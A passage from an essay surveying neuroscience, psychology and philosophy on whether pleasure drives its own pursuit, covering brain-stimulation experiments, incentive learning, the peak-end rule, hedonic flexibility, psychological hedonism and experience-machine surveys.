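*The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* connects the early lever-pressing experiments with a newer treatment, deep brain stimulation for depression that hasn't responded to other treatment. It targets the medial forebrain bundle, a tract that rats press a lever especially vigorously to stimulate. This treatment could provide a better test of how pleasure relates to pursuit, but a trial that only tracks depression over several months can't separate the two. Doctors would need to change the current without telling the patient when,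 and ask each time how good the patient feels and how much they want that setting to continue.

### Did pleasure cause the pursuit?

The rats clearly pursued the current, but it is uncertain whether they enjoyed it. That may have depended on the site, and the forebrain electrodes were more likely to produce pleasure. "Wanting" alone would explain why the rats kept pressing the lever, so the pressing can't show that pleasure caused it. Routtenberg and Lindy's starving rats chose the current over food, but this supports the claim that pleasure takes priority only if the current felt good.

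B-19 probably felt some pleasure, and he clearly pursued the stimulation. But the current also aroused him and produced a compulsion, so it may have caused the pleasure and the button pressing separately. Nobody tested this by blocking one to see whether the other remained.

Pleasure is a poor explanation for the behavior of the woman with the thalamic electrode. She had some erotic feelings, mixed with thirst and anxiety, and she gave up her family life for them while asking her family to stop her. It is hard to believe that she was pursuing happiness when she put the stimulator ahead of her other aims.

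Happiness probably contributed to the later wish of the man with obsessive-compulsive disorder. He had felt it, remembered it the next day, and gave it as his reason. But when he asked, his stimulator was still running at the lower setting in a region that belongs to both the "liking" and the "wanting" systems, so the current may have strengthened the wish directly. He had also found the highest setting too much, and he accepted the refusal. Of the three patients, he is the one whose happiness is least in doubt, yet he pursued it least fiercely. Three people with electrodes in different places can't establish a pattern, but we would expect the opposite if the strength of the pursuit measured the pleasure.

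## Does having felt happiness lead an agent to seek it again?

The man who asked his doctor for a higher setting could seek happiness again more easily than people can regain most pleasures. He knew what had caused the feeling, remembered it the next day, and only had to ask for more.

Suppose Clara swims in a lake on holiday and has a wonderful afternoon. If the pleasure of that afternoon is to bring her back next summer, she has to do five things:

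1. Credit the pleasure to a cause, such as the lake.
2. Store the connection between the lake and the pleasure.
3. Recall it at a time when she can act on it.
4. Forecast that another swim would feel good.
5. Weigh the swim against her other options and choose it.

Clara may be wrong about what made her happy. If it was the company rather than the lake, she may go back alone and not enjoy it. She may forget the afternoon, or remember it only after she has booked a week in the mountains. She may remember it well but expect the water to be too cold this time. Or she may expect to enjoy the lake but visit her mother instead. This last case is compatible with the repeating claim, because she still had some motivation to go back.

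She could also go back without most of these steps. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* (Burton and Balleine, 2022) describes habits as responses that a stimulus triggers because reinforcement has strengthened the link between the two. Someone who opens the biscuit tin whenever the kettle boils needn't remember or expect any pleasure. Cues can also set off dopamine-driven "wanting", as they do in addiction. So when an agent returns to something it once enjoyed, the enjoyment may not be the reason.

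### Rats that have to taste the food first

The best evidence that enjoying something sometimes leads an agent to seek it again comes from the psychologists Bernard Balleine and Anthony Dickinson's research on *incentive learning*, in which an animal learns what an outcome is worth by consuming it.

*Animal emotion* describes an experiment published in 1992 by Balleine, who trained rats that weren't hungry to press a lever for a food new to them, either high-protein pellets or a starchy solution. He then made some of them hungry and let them press the lever again, but no food came, so they couldn't learn anything about it during the test. The hungry rats pressed no more than the others. But another group had eaten one of the foods while hungry before the test, and those rats did adjust their pressing to what the food was now worth to them.

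*On the origin of the reward function* also mentions the reverse experiment, in which Balleine trained hungry rats and then let some of them eat their fill. According to Burton and Balleine, such rats press less only after they have eaten that food while full. In another experiment, hungry rats learned to press a lever and pull a chain, one for pellets and the other for sugar water. When the experimenters made them thirsty instead of hungry, the rats worked harder for the sugar water only if they had already drunk some while thirsty.

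In the first experiment, hunger didn't affect how much the rats pressed the lever until they had experienced eating the food while hungry. Experience may matter even for the simplest food-seeking. Burton and Balleine cite a finding that rat pups deprived of food didn't look for any unless they had previously eaten while deprived.

This seems to conflict with the salt experiment, in which rats short of sodium went straight to the salt lever before they had tasted salt in their new state. Burton and Balleine attribute the difference to two kinds of learning, one for approaching a cue and another for working for an outcome. A change in bodily state can immediately change how attractive a cue is, but it doesn't immediately change an action the animal performs to get a result. The rats were approaching a cue, since nothing they did to the lever produced salt.

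*Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making* reports incentive learning in mice as well, although its main comparison was between groups of only 5 and 11. According to *Memory reconsolidation in aversive and appetitive settings*, however, damage to the basolateral amygdala leaves animals' behaviour insensitive to a fall in an outcome's value. An animal with this damage may well discover that the food has become less good, but this doesn't affect how hard it works for it.

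Burton and Balleine think that eating the food produces an emotional response, which the rat comes to associate with the food. If so, pleasure shows the animal which things are worth going back to, roughly as common sense says. But eating also fills the stomach and supplies nutrients, and the experiments don't clearly separate these effects from the pleasure. Burton and Balleine's glossary defines "liking" as a hedonic response that changes the value of an outcome, so by definition an animal couldn't "like" something without learning from it. To find out whether an animal can feel pleasure without this learning, we would need an independent sign of pleasure, such as the facial reactions to sugar. And even if this kind of learning needs pleasure, the findings in dopamine-depleted rats suggest that pleasure isn't enough to make an animal pursue something.

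After eating pellets while hungry, the rats worked harder for pellets. Like Ben with his song, they had learned something about the food, but this doesn't show that they wanted to feel that way again. Incentive learning is much better evidence that an agent will seek the food again than that it will seek the feeling again.

### Choosing more pain

People can describe their memories, so psychologists can compare how an experience felt with how it seemed afterwards. Daniel Kahneman distinguished three kinds of utility. *Experienced utility* is how good or bad an experience feels from moment to moment. *Remembered utility* is how good or bad the person later judges it to have been. *Decision utility* is the weight an option has in the person's choices. If people always chose to repeat whatever had felt best, the three would match.

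Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, showed that they can differ. Thirty-two male students at the University of California each held one hand in painfully cold 14°C water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it there for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by about one degree. The warmer water still hurt, but less. On a scale from 0 to 14, average discomfort was about 8.4 after 60 seconds in both trials and fell by 2.65 points during the extra 30 seconds.

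The students expected a third trial, and the experimenter asked which of the first two they wanted to repeat. The long trial contained all the pain of the short one plus more, so anyone who wanted to minimise pain should have chosen the short one. But 22 of the 32 students chose the long one. Of the 21 students whose discomfort had fallen by at least two points at the end, 17 chose the long trial, compared with 5 of the other 11. In a replication without the moment-by-moment ratings, 24 of 37 participants chose it.

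Most of the students knew which trial had lasted longer, but this hardly influenced their choice. They went by which trial they remembered as less unpleasant, and on average they remembered the long one that way, which Kahneman and colleagues call "simply wrong". Decision utility followed remembered utility, and experienced utility dropped out. (One student was heard muttering that his choice didn't seem to make much sense.)

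Kahneman and colleagues believe these students would have taken their hands out of the slowly warming water if someone had offered them a dry towel after 60 seconds. They didn't test this, but it is hard to doubt. If they are right, someone can want an experience to end even when continuing it will make him more likely to choose it again, which is a good reason to keep the prolonging and repeating claims separate.

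This was a choice between two pains, and nobody sought either out. The closest evidence for pleasure comes from *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes* (Fredrickson and Kahneman, 1993). In that study, 32 people watched short films, some unpleasant and some pleasant, such as one of penguins at play. Some versions were three times as long as others. How people felt at the most intense moment and at the end predicted their overall judgement well, and the film's length added little. Psychologists call this the *peak-end rule*. *The Peak–End Rule and Retrospective Emotional Valence in Digital Learning Tasks* cites similar evidence from medical pain and unpleasant sounds, but adds that length may matter when something draws attention to it.

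If the rule applies to Clara, spending an afternoon in the lake won't necessarily make her more eager to return than spending half an hour there would have. A dull walk back to the car might even make her less eager, though it wouldn't take away any of the pleasure she had already felt.

### Predicting a pleasure

A person can remember a pleasure correctly and still predict the next one badly. Psychologists call predictions of one's own feelings *affective forecasting*. Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson, who did much of the early research on it, found that people commonly overestimate how strongly and for how long an event will affect them. A man who tracks down the sugary cereal of his childhood makes a different mistake if he remembers correctly how much he enjoyed it but forgets that his tastes have changed.

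Forecasts of pleasure may also depend too much on the high points. *Are Student Teachers' Overall Expected Emotions Regarding Their Future Life* compared what student teachers expected to feel in particular situations at work with what they expected to feel overall. Their overall forecast of pleasure was only 1.44 points below the best moment they expected. Their overall forecast of discomfort was 3.02 points from the worst moment and close to the average. The study didn't measure how they felt once they were teaching, so it doesn't show that their forecasts were wrong. But someone who forecasts this way will tend to pursue things that have a few very pleasant moments, even if the rest is tedious.

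Errors in predicting pleasure can make someone more or less likely to seek it again. She may return to something she only mildly enjoyed because she overestimates how much she will enjoy it next time, or avoid something she loved because she underestimates it.

### Enjoying things without looking forward to them

If forecasting pleasure were a separate step from feeling it, someone should be able to enjoy things normally but expect little enjoyment from them. Clinicians call a loss of pleasure *anhedonia*. It is *anticipatory* when people lose pleasure in looking forward to things, and *consummatory* when they lose pleasure in the things themselves. David Gard and colleagues published a questionnaire in 2006 to measure the two separately, according to *Trait Anticipatory Pleasure Predicts Effort Expenditure for Reward*. As its title indicates, that paper links the pleasure people take in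 anticipation to how hard they will work for a reward.

*Rationale and Challenges for a New Instrument for Remote Measurement* describes a 2007 study in which Gard and colleagues looked for the same split in the daily lives of people with schizophrenia. Fifteen patients and 12 healthy people carried pagers for a week. Seven times a day, they wrote down what they were doing and how much they were enjoying it, then what they were looking forward to and how much they expected to enjoy that. The patients enjoyed their current activities as much as the healthy group did. But they did goal-directed activities less often, and less often looked forward to them or expected to enjoy them. Their anticipation of other activities was normal.

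This finding hasn't held up well, so it is weak evidence that happiness can fail to lead to pursuit because people don't anticipate more of it. In a larger study, Gard and colleagues telephoned 47 patients and 41 healthy people four times a day and found no such deficit in anticipation. *Diminished Anticipatory and Consummatory Pleasure in Dysphoria* says that recent studies of daily life suggest anticipation is intact in schizophrenia. *Increased cortical structural covariance correlates with anhedonia in schizophrenia* cites a meta-analysis in which patients had less pleasure than healthy people, both in anticipation and in the moment. It adds that most studies included patients taking antipsychotic drugs, which act on dopamine and may affect the results.

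The original study had only 27 participants, and later results contradict it in both directions. It's still plausible that a person can enjoy things without looking forward to them, but schizophrenia isn't the clear example it once appeared to be.

### What do happy people do next?

So far the question has been whether a past pleasure brings someone back. A more immediate question is whether a person who is happy now spends the next few hours trying to stay happy.

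Duane Wegener and Richard Petty argued in 1994 that happy people take particular care to choose activities that will keep them happy. Almost anything will cheer up someone who is miserable, but most activities would make someone who feels wonderful feel worse, so she has more reason to consider how each one will affect her mood. They called this the *hedonic contingency* hypothesis and supported it with laboratory experiments in which people in different moods chose what to watch. *The moderating role of specific self-efficacy in the impact of positive mood* describes a further prediction, that people in a good mood do better at tasks they enjoy and worse at unpleasant ones.

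In *Hedonism and the choice of everyday activities* (2016), Taquet, Quoidbach and colleagues studied choices in daily life using data from a French phone app. The app asked users at random times how happy they were, from 0 to 100, and which of 25 kinds of activity they were doing. The researchers analysed 245,006 questionnaires from 28,212 people, with an average age of 28, and related each person's mood to what they were doing at their next questionnaire, up to 12 hours later.

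| Later activity | Earlier mood that went with it | Increase in odds per 10 points of mood |
|---|---|---|
| Sport | Lower | 12.9% |
| Going out into nature | Lower | 9.2% |
| Chatting | Lower | 6.8% |
| Queuing | Higher | 5.7% |
| Working | Higher | 5.1% |
| Housework | Higher | 3.6% |

Taquet and colleagues illustrate the size of these effects by calculating what an average person would do on a Sunday afternoon. If she scored 10 for happiness that morning, she would have a 4.32 per cent chance of being out in nature, compared with 2.08 per cent if she scored 90. Her chance of doing housework would be 4.43 per cent after the unhappy morning and 5.64 per cent after the happy one. They call this pattern *hedonic flexibility*, meaning that people look for something to cheer them up when they feel bad and are more willing to do chores when they feel good.

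If this is right, it counts against the everyday inference, because happy people would be less inclined than unhappy ones to seek more happiness. But there is a serious problem with the statistics, because Taquet and colleagues adjusted for people's mood at the *later* questionnaire, while they were doing the activity. If two people both score 60 in the evening, but one scored 30 at lunchtime and the other 90, the person whose mood has risen is more likely to be doing something enjoyable, and the person whose mood has fallen is more likely to be doing a chore. Comparing people with the same later mood would therefore tend to produce the pattern in the table even if their earlier mood had no influence on what they chose to do.

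Taquet and colleagues adjusted for later mood so that the result wouldn't merely reflect the link between earlier and later mood. However, the activity partly causes the later mood, and adjusting for an effect of the thing you are trying to explain can create an association where there was none. They also tested whether daily routines could explain the result, but still adjusted for later mood. The figure for queuing is another reason for doubt, since it's hard to believe that happiness makes people want to queue. Hedonic flexibility may still be real, but we can't tell from these odds how strong it is.

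*From affect to action* (Quoidbach, Sugitani and colleagues, 2019) found a similar pattern among 245 Japanese and 229 American adults, who reported what they had done and felt the previous day. This is some evidence that the pattern is not peculiar to French app users, although several of the researchers were the same. A follow-up, *Mood Homeostasis, Low Mood, and History of Depression* (Taquet, Quoidbach and colleagues, 2020), scored how far people's activities tended to stabilise their mood. The score was 0.68 for people without a history of depression and 0.03 for people with one. Depressed people may lose the habit of doing things that would cheer them up, or those things may no longer cheer them up.

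*Affective Influences on the Intensity of Mental Effort* describes an experiment that doesn't have the same statistical problem. The experiment used videos to put people in a good, bad or neutral mood, then asked them to try to feel good within five minutes. Their blood pressure, a measure of effort, rose more in the bad-mood group than in the other two, which didn't differ. This doesn't show that the happy group cared less about feeling good, because the theory behind the experiment predicted the same result on the assumption that happy people want to feel good but find it easy.

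Colombo, Pavani and colleagues (2021), in *Savoring the present*, asked 85 Spanish students three times a day for two weeks how good they felt and what they were doing to savour the feeling, such as concentrating on it or sharing it with friends. The worse they felt at one prompt, the more they had increased their savouring by the next. Within a single prompt, though, students savoured more when they felt better. This fits the prolonging claim, but it could also arise because savouring makes people feel better, and because a student who feels awful can hardly report concentrating on a good feeling.

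Happy people may protect their mood for the next few minutes, then use it to get things done over the next few hours. That would roughly reconcile the laboratory findings with those from the phone app. *Positive affect predicts engagement in healthy behaviors within a day* fits this explanation, since good feelings among 197 students predicted healthy behaviour later the same day but not the next day. *If the party is good, you can stay longer* reports that people who are better at enjoying pleasures spend more time on them. The two papers' findings are compatible, because someone can enjoy pleasures more than other people do and still do her chores on the days she feels better.

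### Satiety and adaptation

Pleasures also wear off. *Satiety* is the temporary loss of appetite for something after having enough of it, and it explains why even a greedy person stops eating strawberries. Experimenters rely on satiety too, and *Performance in a GO/NOGO perceptual task* describes feeding mice beforehand as an effective way to reduce their motivation for a reward. Satiety can be specific to one food, so a rat that has had its fill of that food will still work for another.

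Being full reduces the pursuit of food less automatically than it reduces the pleasure of eating it. Balleine's rats kept pressing a lever for food when they were full, until they had eaten that food while full. People do something similar when they order a dessert because they remember loving it, then find they are too full to enjoy it.

An agent can tire of strawberries without tiring of happiness. An agent that wanted only strawberries would stop when it had eaten enough, whereas one that wanted to feel good would move on to music or a hot bath, and would stop looking only if it tired of feeling good altogether. Olds's rats with hypothalamic electrodes showed little sign of satiety, but we don't know whether they felt good.

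*Adaptation* is slower and can last much longer. A person who moves into a house with a sea view may delight in it every morning in June and barely notice it by December. In 1978 Philip Brickman and colleagues reported that 22 lottery winners were not significantly happier than a comparison group, and took less pleasure in ordinary events such as eating breakfast. The study was small and didn't measure the winners' happiness before they won, so it can't show that they had adapted.

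If the view no longer delights the homeowner, she feels less pleasure that could make her want more of it. But she may remember that June as vividly as ever, and if she wants to feel that happy again, she may start looking at other houses.

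## Do people put happiness above everything else?

If the homeowner gave up her job and her friends to chase the feeling of that June from one new house to the next, she would be putting happiness above her other aims. Few people who want to be happy go that far. According to *psychological hedonism*, all of a person's intrinsic (or *ultimate*) desires aim at her own pleasure or at avoiding her own pain. On this view, the rest of us want the same thing as the homeowner but pursue it more sensibly. This is a claim about motives, whereas *prudential* hedonism is a claim about value, namely that only pleasure and pain make a life go better or worse for the person living it.

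The priority claim is true only if psychological hedonism, or something close to it, is true. Suppose Clara has two ultimate desires, one for her own happiness and one for her mother's health. The priority claim is true of her only if she chooses her own happiness whenever the two conflict, exactly as a hedonist would. So if people sometimes knowingly give up happiness for reasons other than gaining more of it later, that counts against both the priority claim and psychological hedonism.

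### The case for psychological hedonism

The theory is attractive mainly because it explains a great deal with one kind of motive. People stand in the rain for concert tickets, let dentists drill their teeth and save for retirement, each time accepting something unpleasant now for a better balance of pleasure later. The theory also explains why rewards and punishments change what people do. It can even be applied to kindness, which looks like an exception. Mohammed ibn al-Jahm al-Barmaki argued in the ninth century that nobody deserves thanks for kindness, because the kind man wants a reward from God, or praise, or else is tender-hearted and helps to soothe his own feelings.

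David Hume offered a harder case, a mother who ruins her health nursing a sick child and then dies of grief when the child dies. A hedonist can reply that she would have felt even worse if she had left the child alone. That may be true, but it doesn't show that she stayed to avoid the feeling. The hedonist's explanation gives the mother fewer ultimate desires, but it adds a belief that nursing the child is the best way to manage her own feelings. It's simpler to suppose that she wants the child to live.

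Another popular but bad argument for the theory is that people do whatever they do voluntarily because they want to, so they are always after their own satisfaction. But a desire is satisfied when the thing wanted happens, whether or not anyone feels satisfied. A man who buys life insurance so that his daughter will have enough money after his death won't be there to feel satisfied when she receives it. Joel Feinberg mocked the argument in 1958 with an imaginary cross-examination of someone who claims that people desire only satisfaction. Asked what is being satisfied, the person answers that it is people's desires. Asked what those desires are for, the person answers that they are for satisfaction, which leads back to the first question, and so on forever.

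A more careful hedonist might use Barlassina's model of the menu, on which we choose the option that feels best when we imagine it. But even if all choices worked like that, we could enjoy imagining an option in which we feel no pleasure. The man with the insurance policy may like the thought of his daughter living comfortably, even though he will feel nothing by then.

### Butler's argument

Joseph Butler, an English bishop, gave the classic argument against psychological hedonism in his *Fifteen Sermons* (1726). He noticed that many pleasures depend on a desire for something else. Revenge pleases only someone who wants his enemy to suffer, and a friend's promotion pleases only someone who wants the friend to do well. Butler concluded that people must desire things other than pleasure, because otherwise these pleasures wouldn't exist.

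Butler's claim doesn't hold for all pleasures, since Ana enjoyed a song that she had never heard before and so hadn't wanted to hear. Even where it does hold, it doesn't refute psychological hedonism. In *Unto Others* (1998), Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson point out that a desire for food can come before the pleasure of eating and still be a means to it. Someone may want to feel pleasure, believe that eating will bring it, and therefore want to eat. Her desire for food is real but not ultimate, and psychological hedonists deny only that people have *ultimate* desires for anything besides pleasure.

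Butler's argument is stronger for pleasures that depend on caring about something. A goal thrills a football fan but not her neighbour, apparently because the fan wanted her team to score. If she wanted the goal only for the thrill, why would it thrill her? The hedonist can say that some things simply please us, as sugar pleases a newborn baby, and that the fan has learned that goals are one of them. But her thrill would probably disappear if she stopped caring who won. It seems more likely that she first went to matches for the atmosphere and gradually came to care about the team. John Stuart Mill thought people come to love money in much the same way, first for what it buys and later for its own sake. If that is right, pleasure can produce an ultimate desire for something other than pleasure, and that desire can then compete with the desire to feel good.

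### The paradox of hedonism

Mill also thought that people who aim directly at happiness tend to miss it. He wrote in his *Autobiography*, "Ask yourself whether you are happy, and you cease to be so." Sidgwick called this the paradox of hedonism. It could happen in at least two ways. Checking how much you are enjoying a conversation takes your attention away from it. And, by Butler's point about caring, a man who sees his friends only as sources of pleasure will miss the pleasures that come from being fond of them.

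Sidgwick thought a sensible hedonist could still pursue pleasure by thinking about it less and taking up other interests. This makes psychological hedonism harder to test, because someone who never thinks about her own happiness could be following the best strategy for getting it. But if she becomes so fond of her friends that she would give up happiness for them, she has stopped being a hedonist.

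The paradox also depends on how people normally get pleasure. An electrode that produced bliss directly wouldn't require its user to care about anything, so this obstacle would be gone. To find out whether people put happiness first, it would help to offer them happiness that doesn't depend on friends or winning matches, and see if they accept.

### The experience machine

Nozick's *The Experience Machine*, a passage in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), describes such an offer. Neuropsychologists can give you any experience you like. You would think and feel that you were writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank "with electrodes attached to your brain". Everyone else could plug in too, so nobody would need you outside. Nozick asked whether you should plug in for life. He expected people to refuse, and took this to show that something matters to us besides how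 our experiences feel. A 1989 version, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, makes clear that you wouldn't remember plugging in.

Philosophers have mostly used the experience machine to argue against prudential hedonism. That argument infers what is good for people from what they prefer, and the inference is open to dispute. The machine tests psychological hedonism more directly, because that theory predicts that people who understand and believe the offer will accept it.

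Most people say they would not enter Nozick's experience machine. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) gave Nozick's 1974 scenario to 79 first-year marketing and philosophy students, and 66 (84 per cent) preferred reality. In a 2020 poll of professional philosophers, reported in PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 77 per cent of 1,642 respondents were against entering or leaned against it, and 13 per cent were for it or leaned towards it.

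Some of the students' reasons for refusing don't show that they valued anything above happiness. About a third of those who refused seem to have rejected part of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine might break down. In the 1974 version, people leave the tank every two years to choose new experiences, and another 9 per cent said something like "getting out every two years would be depressing", which is a reason a hedonist could give.

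Others mentioned their responsibilities, and one philosopher in a later study wrote, "I cannot ignore my husband and son." The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says such answers break the rules of the thought experiment, because Nozick told readers not to worry about people who might need them. That is fair if the question is what makes a life good for the person living it. But someone who turns down a lifetime of bliss because of her husband and son is putting them above her own happiness, so her answer is one of the most informative about whether people put happiness above everything else.

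### Telling people they are already inside

Felipe De Brigard suspected that people refuse the experience machine because they dislike leaving the life they know, whether or not it is real. Psychologists call an irrational preference for keeping things as they are *status quo bias*. In a study published in 2010, he reversed the choice by asking students to imagine officials telling them that they had spent their lives in an experience machine by mistake: "You were not supposed to be connected; someone else was" (quoted in McConnell Center's 2022 blog post *a response to experience machine*). The students could go back to their real lives, or stay connected and have the memory of the conversation removed.

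According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54 per cent chose reality when the scenario didn't describe their real life. That fell to 13 per cent when the scenario said they were really prisoners in a maximum security prison, and was 50 per cent when it said they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco.

If people refused Nozick's machine because they valued reality very highly, many more of these students should have wanted to leave. But the results don't support psychological hedonism either. Life as a rich artist in Monaco sounds more pleasant than the life of a typical student, but half of them turned it down. If they stayed because they were attached to their lives, they wanted something besides pleasure. A hedonist would have to say that they expected to be less happy in Monaco, or that they wanted only pleasure and chose badly.

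The groups were small, with only three of 24 students choosing prison, and De Brigard didn't try Nozick's original scenario on the same students. The philosopher Basil Smith tested a similar reversal on a more varied group from two countries and emphasised that leaving would mean starting a new life outside. In his version 71 per cent preferred to stay, compared with 59 per cent in a version of De Brigard's that also emphasised how different the outside life would be. Smith thinks people may be trying to keep their relationships, and Weijers (2018) acknowledges in *Experience machine experiments* that this could be a rational choice rather than a bias. De Brigard still defends his explanation, status quo bias, and adds risk aversion to it in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025).

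### Choosing for Boris

Weijers tried to remove status quo bias by asking about a stranger called Boris. Boris has unknowingly spent half his life in reality and half in a machine, and nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must choose between reality and the machine for the rest of his life. The students had to ignore the effects on his family and society, assume that the machine works perfectly, and say what is "the best thing for Boris to do for himself". About 55 per cent of the 77 who answered chose the machine, compared with 16 per cent for Nozick's original scenario.

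An earlier round of Weijers's experiments suggests that status quo bias explains only part of the difference. In that round, 60 per cent of 124 students recommended the machine when Boris had already lived half his life in one, and 48 per cent of 93 did when he hadn't. So his history made a difference of about 12 points, and the rest of the rise from 16 per cent probably comes from other changes, such as choosing for a stranger.

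That change matters because what people recommend to a stranger may not be what they want for themselves. *The experience machine and the expertise defense* (Löhr, 2018) mentions participants who reject the machine for themselves but would advise a stranger to enter it permanently. They may think the machine offers a better life and still not want it. Weijers's result is a problem for people who use the machine to argue against prudential hedonism, but it gives much less support to psychological hedonism, which is about what people want.

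In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) objects that Boris's two lives aren't equally pleasant. Someone can value contact with reality and still think that a large enough gain in pleasure outweighs it. This would also explain why De Brigard's students were more eager to avoid prison than Monaco. Rowland rewrote the story so that both lives were equally happy, and 73 of 81 people recruited online chose reality for Boris. They couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good, although only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference.

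Rowland's result suggests that people care about something besides pleasure, but it can't show that they would give up any pleasure to get it. Weijers and Nicholls (*Freebie Problem*, 2018) and others have pointed to a related weakness. If people can choose reality without giving up any pleasure, anyone who thinks there is even a small chance that reality matters should choose it.

### A pill instead of a machine

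Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) found that 29 per cent of people accepted the machine in a short version of Nozick's scenario, while 53 per cent accepted a pill that would provide the pleasant experiences. A pill is more familiar than a tank and electrodes. It also changes how people feel without replacing the world they perceive, so someone who takes it can still see her actual friends.

Responses to the pill therefore don't show whether people value reality, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, but they are useful evidence about whether people put happiness first. If the pill and the machine seemed equally pleasant to them, many people will accept a great deal of extra happiness when they have to give up little else, but refuse it when they have to give up the world they live in. We'd expect this if happiness were one important aim among several. Nearly half refused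 even the pill, perhaps because they didn't want to feel delighted at events such as funerals.

Of these studies, Inglis (2021) tested the offer most like wireheading. She asked people at a Chinese university to imagine a future in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that produces constant, heroin-like pleasure with no simulated world. Only 5.3 per cent agreed that this was a good future that we should try to achieve. However, she asked about everyone's future, and a person might think it wrong to connect the whole world but still want a machine for themselves.

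### Could the refusals be hedonistic after all?

Matthew Silverstein, defending hedonism in 2000, argued that people who refuse the machine are still moved by pleasure, because the desire for pleasure shapes all their other desires. On one reading, this means that people learned to care about real friends and real achievements because caring about them has usually felt good. That may well be true, but like the football fan, they could now care about these things for their own sake.

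The other possibility is that refusing is the more comfortable choice. People may find the thought of floating in a tank horrible and say no to make the feeling stop, just as some people avoid the dentist and suffer for it later. This could explain some refusals. But a person who gives up a lifetime of bliss to avoid a minute of dread isn't putting her happiness as a whole above everything else, even if discomfort motivates her. And if the dread comes from the thought of abandoning her children, the hedonist still has to explain why that thought is so painful to someone who ultimately wants only to feel good.

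There is more reason to doubt whether people would do what they say. Smith objected that nobody filling in a questionnaire is really facing the choice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that people probably judge value better when they are calm. That is a reasonable defence of using their answers to judge what is valuable, but not of using them to predict what would motivate someone actually facing the choice.

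Most respondents offered Nozick's machine said they would not give up their real lives for more happiness. Presumably all of them had been happy at some time, so having felt ordinary happiness evidently doesn't make people willing, at least in a hypothetical choice, to trade everything else for it. But none of them had felt what the machine offers. They had to imagine it, and people are often wrong about how much they will enjoy things. Someone who had already spent an hour in the machine might answer differently.

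## Why would evolution tie pleasure to pursuit, and can the tie come loose?

The experience machine forces people to choose between pleasure and everything else they care about. People face that choice less often in daily life, because what feels good to a person or an animal is often what they need. Food is pleasant to a hungry animal and rest to a tired one, while burns and suffocation are horrible. This suggests an answer to Alston's puzzle about why animals pursue pleasure instead of ignoring it, which is that animals drawn to the wrong things died out. But that answer assumes that feelings motivate animals at all, which some philosophers deny.

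### James's argument

*Epiphenomenalism* is the view that feelings have no physical effects. On this view, activity in the brain produces both the pleasure of eating and the movement of the hand towards the plate, and the pleasure adds nothing to the movement. William James argued against it in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), roughly as follows:

1. Beneficial things mostly feel good, and harmful things mostly feel bad.
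2. If feelings affect behaviour, natural selection explains this match. An animal that enjoyed suffocating would put its head under water and live for four or five minutes.
3. If feelings have no effects, selection can't favour one feeling over another. Burning might as well be delightful and breathing agony.
4. So the match is evidence that feelings have effects.

James credited the second premise to Spencer and others. He knew of exceptions to the first, such as drunkenness, but thought they involved experiences that are either not vital or not universal.

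Karl Popper later made the argument more bluntly. He said that feelings would be useless if epiphenomenalism were true, and that useless features don't evolve. Hedda Hassel Mørch, in *The Evolutionary Argument for Phenomenal Powers* (2017), points out that useless features do evolve, as by-products of useful ones. Men's nipples are a familiar example. James's version survives this objection because he asks why we have these particular feelings and not others.

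The epiphenomenalist replies that selection acts on the brain states that produce the feelings. Suppose a brain state makes an animal approach things and also produces pleasure. Animals in which ripe fruit causes this state eat the fruit and leave more offspring. After many generations, fruit reliably causes the state and so tastes pleasant, even though the pleasure plays no part in making the animals eat.

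James could ask why the brain state behind approach should produce pleasure rather than pain. The epiphenomenalist has to assume a law of nature that connects that state to pleasure. But William Robinson and Joseph Corabi have argued that James's allies need similar assumptions. Interactionists, who think that feelings are non-physical and affect the brain, have to assume a law on which pleasure causes pursuit rather than, say, sneezing. Physicalists, who think that feelings are physical, have to assume that pleasure is identical to a state that causes pursuit. If each side may assume what it needs, the match between feeling and benefit doesn't support one view over the others. Mørch accepts this criticism of the usual theories.

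Defining pleasure as whatever makes a creature pursue things would, like Spencer's definition, only settle how we use the word. The dispute matters because epiphenomenalism would undermine the everyday inference. Even if happy animals reliably went back for more of what pleased them, they would never do so *because* it pleased them.

### A power in the feeling itself

According to Mørch's *phenomenal powers view*, pleasure makes whoever feels it try to pursue it simply because of how it feels, unless another motive interferes. Like reflexive imperativism, this view treats the motivation as part of the feeling, but it attributes that motivation to the feeling's quality rather than to a command.

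Mørch imagines Maya, who has never been able to feel pain. Maya grew up in isolation and knows only that pain is an experience that goes with certain bodily states. Doctors cure her, and she then steps on a nail. Mørch thinks this single experience would be enough for Maya to predict that the feeling will always make her, and anyone else who has it, try to avoid it. If pain has any power because of how it feels, it is hard to conceive of it making her do anything else. In a later paper, Mørch makes this inconceivability her main argument.

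If she is right, James's argument works again. The view has one general principle, that feelings produce their effects because of how they feel. Anyone who knows what pleasure is like can then work out that it makes animals try to pursue things, and selection will favour animals in which useful things cause pleasure. We don't need a separate law for each feeling, or a further explanation of why pleasure attracts us.

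But it is hard to judge what Maya would know, because we have associated pain with injury all our lives, and a nail through the foot is repulsive whatever it feels like. Mørch says the argument applies equally to pleasure, but a pleasant version of the story is less convincing. Suppose someone feels calm contentment for the first time while sitting on a bench in the sun. She might predict only that it will leave her sitting there.

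Some people bite the inside of their cheek or press a bruise because they like the sensation. Mørch explains masochism by a further motive, such as a greater pleasure that comes with the pain, but some cheek-biters would say they like the pain itself. She could answer that a pain they like isn't unpleasant, so it isn't pain in the sense she means. That may be true, but to show it she would need a sign of unpleasantness other than avoidance.

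The rats without dopamine, which reacted normally to sugar but never went for food, are another difficulty for Mørch's view. If they felt pleasure, her view implies that the pleasure should have made them try to prolong it, unless something interfered. She can say that they felt nothing, or that they tried and failed, since she concedes that her view might predict only trying. We can't easily check either answer.

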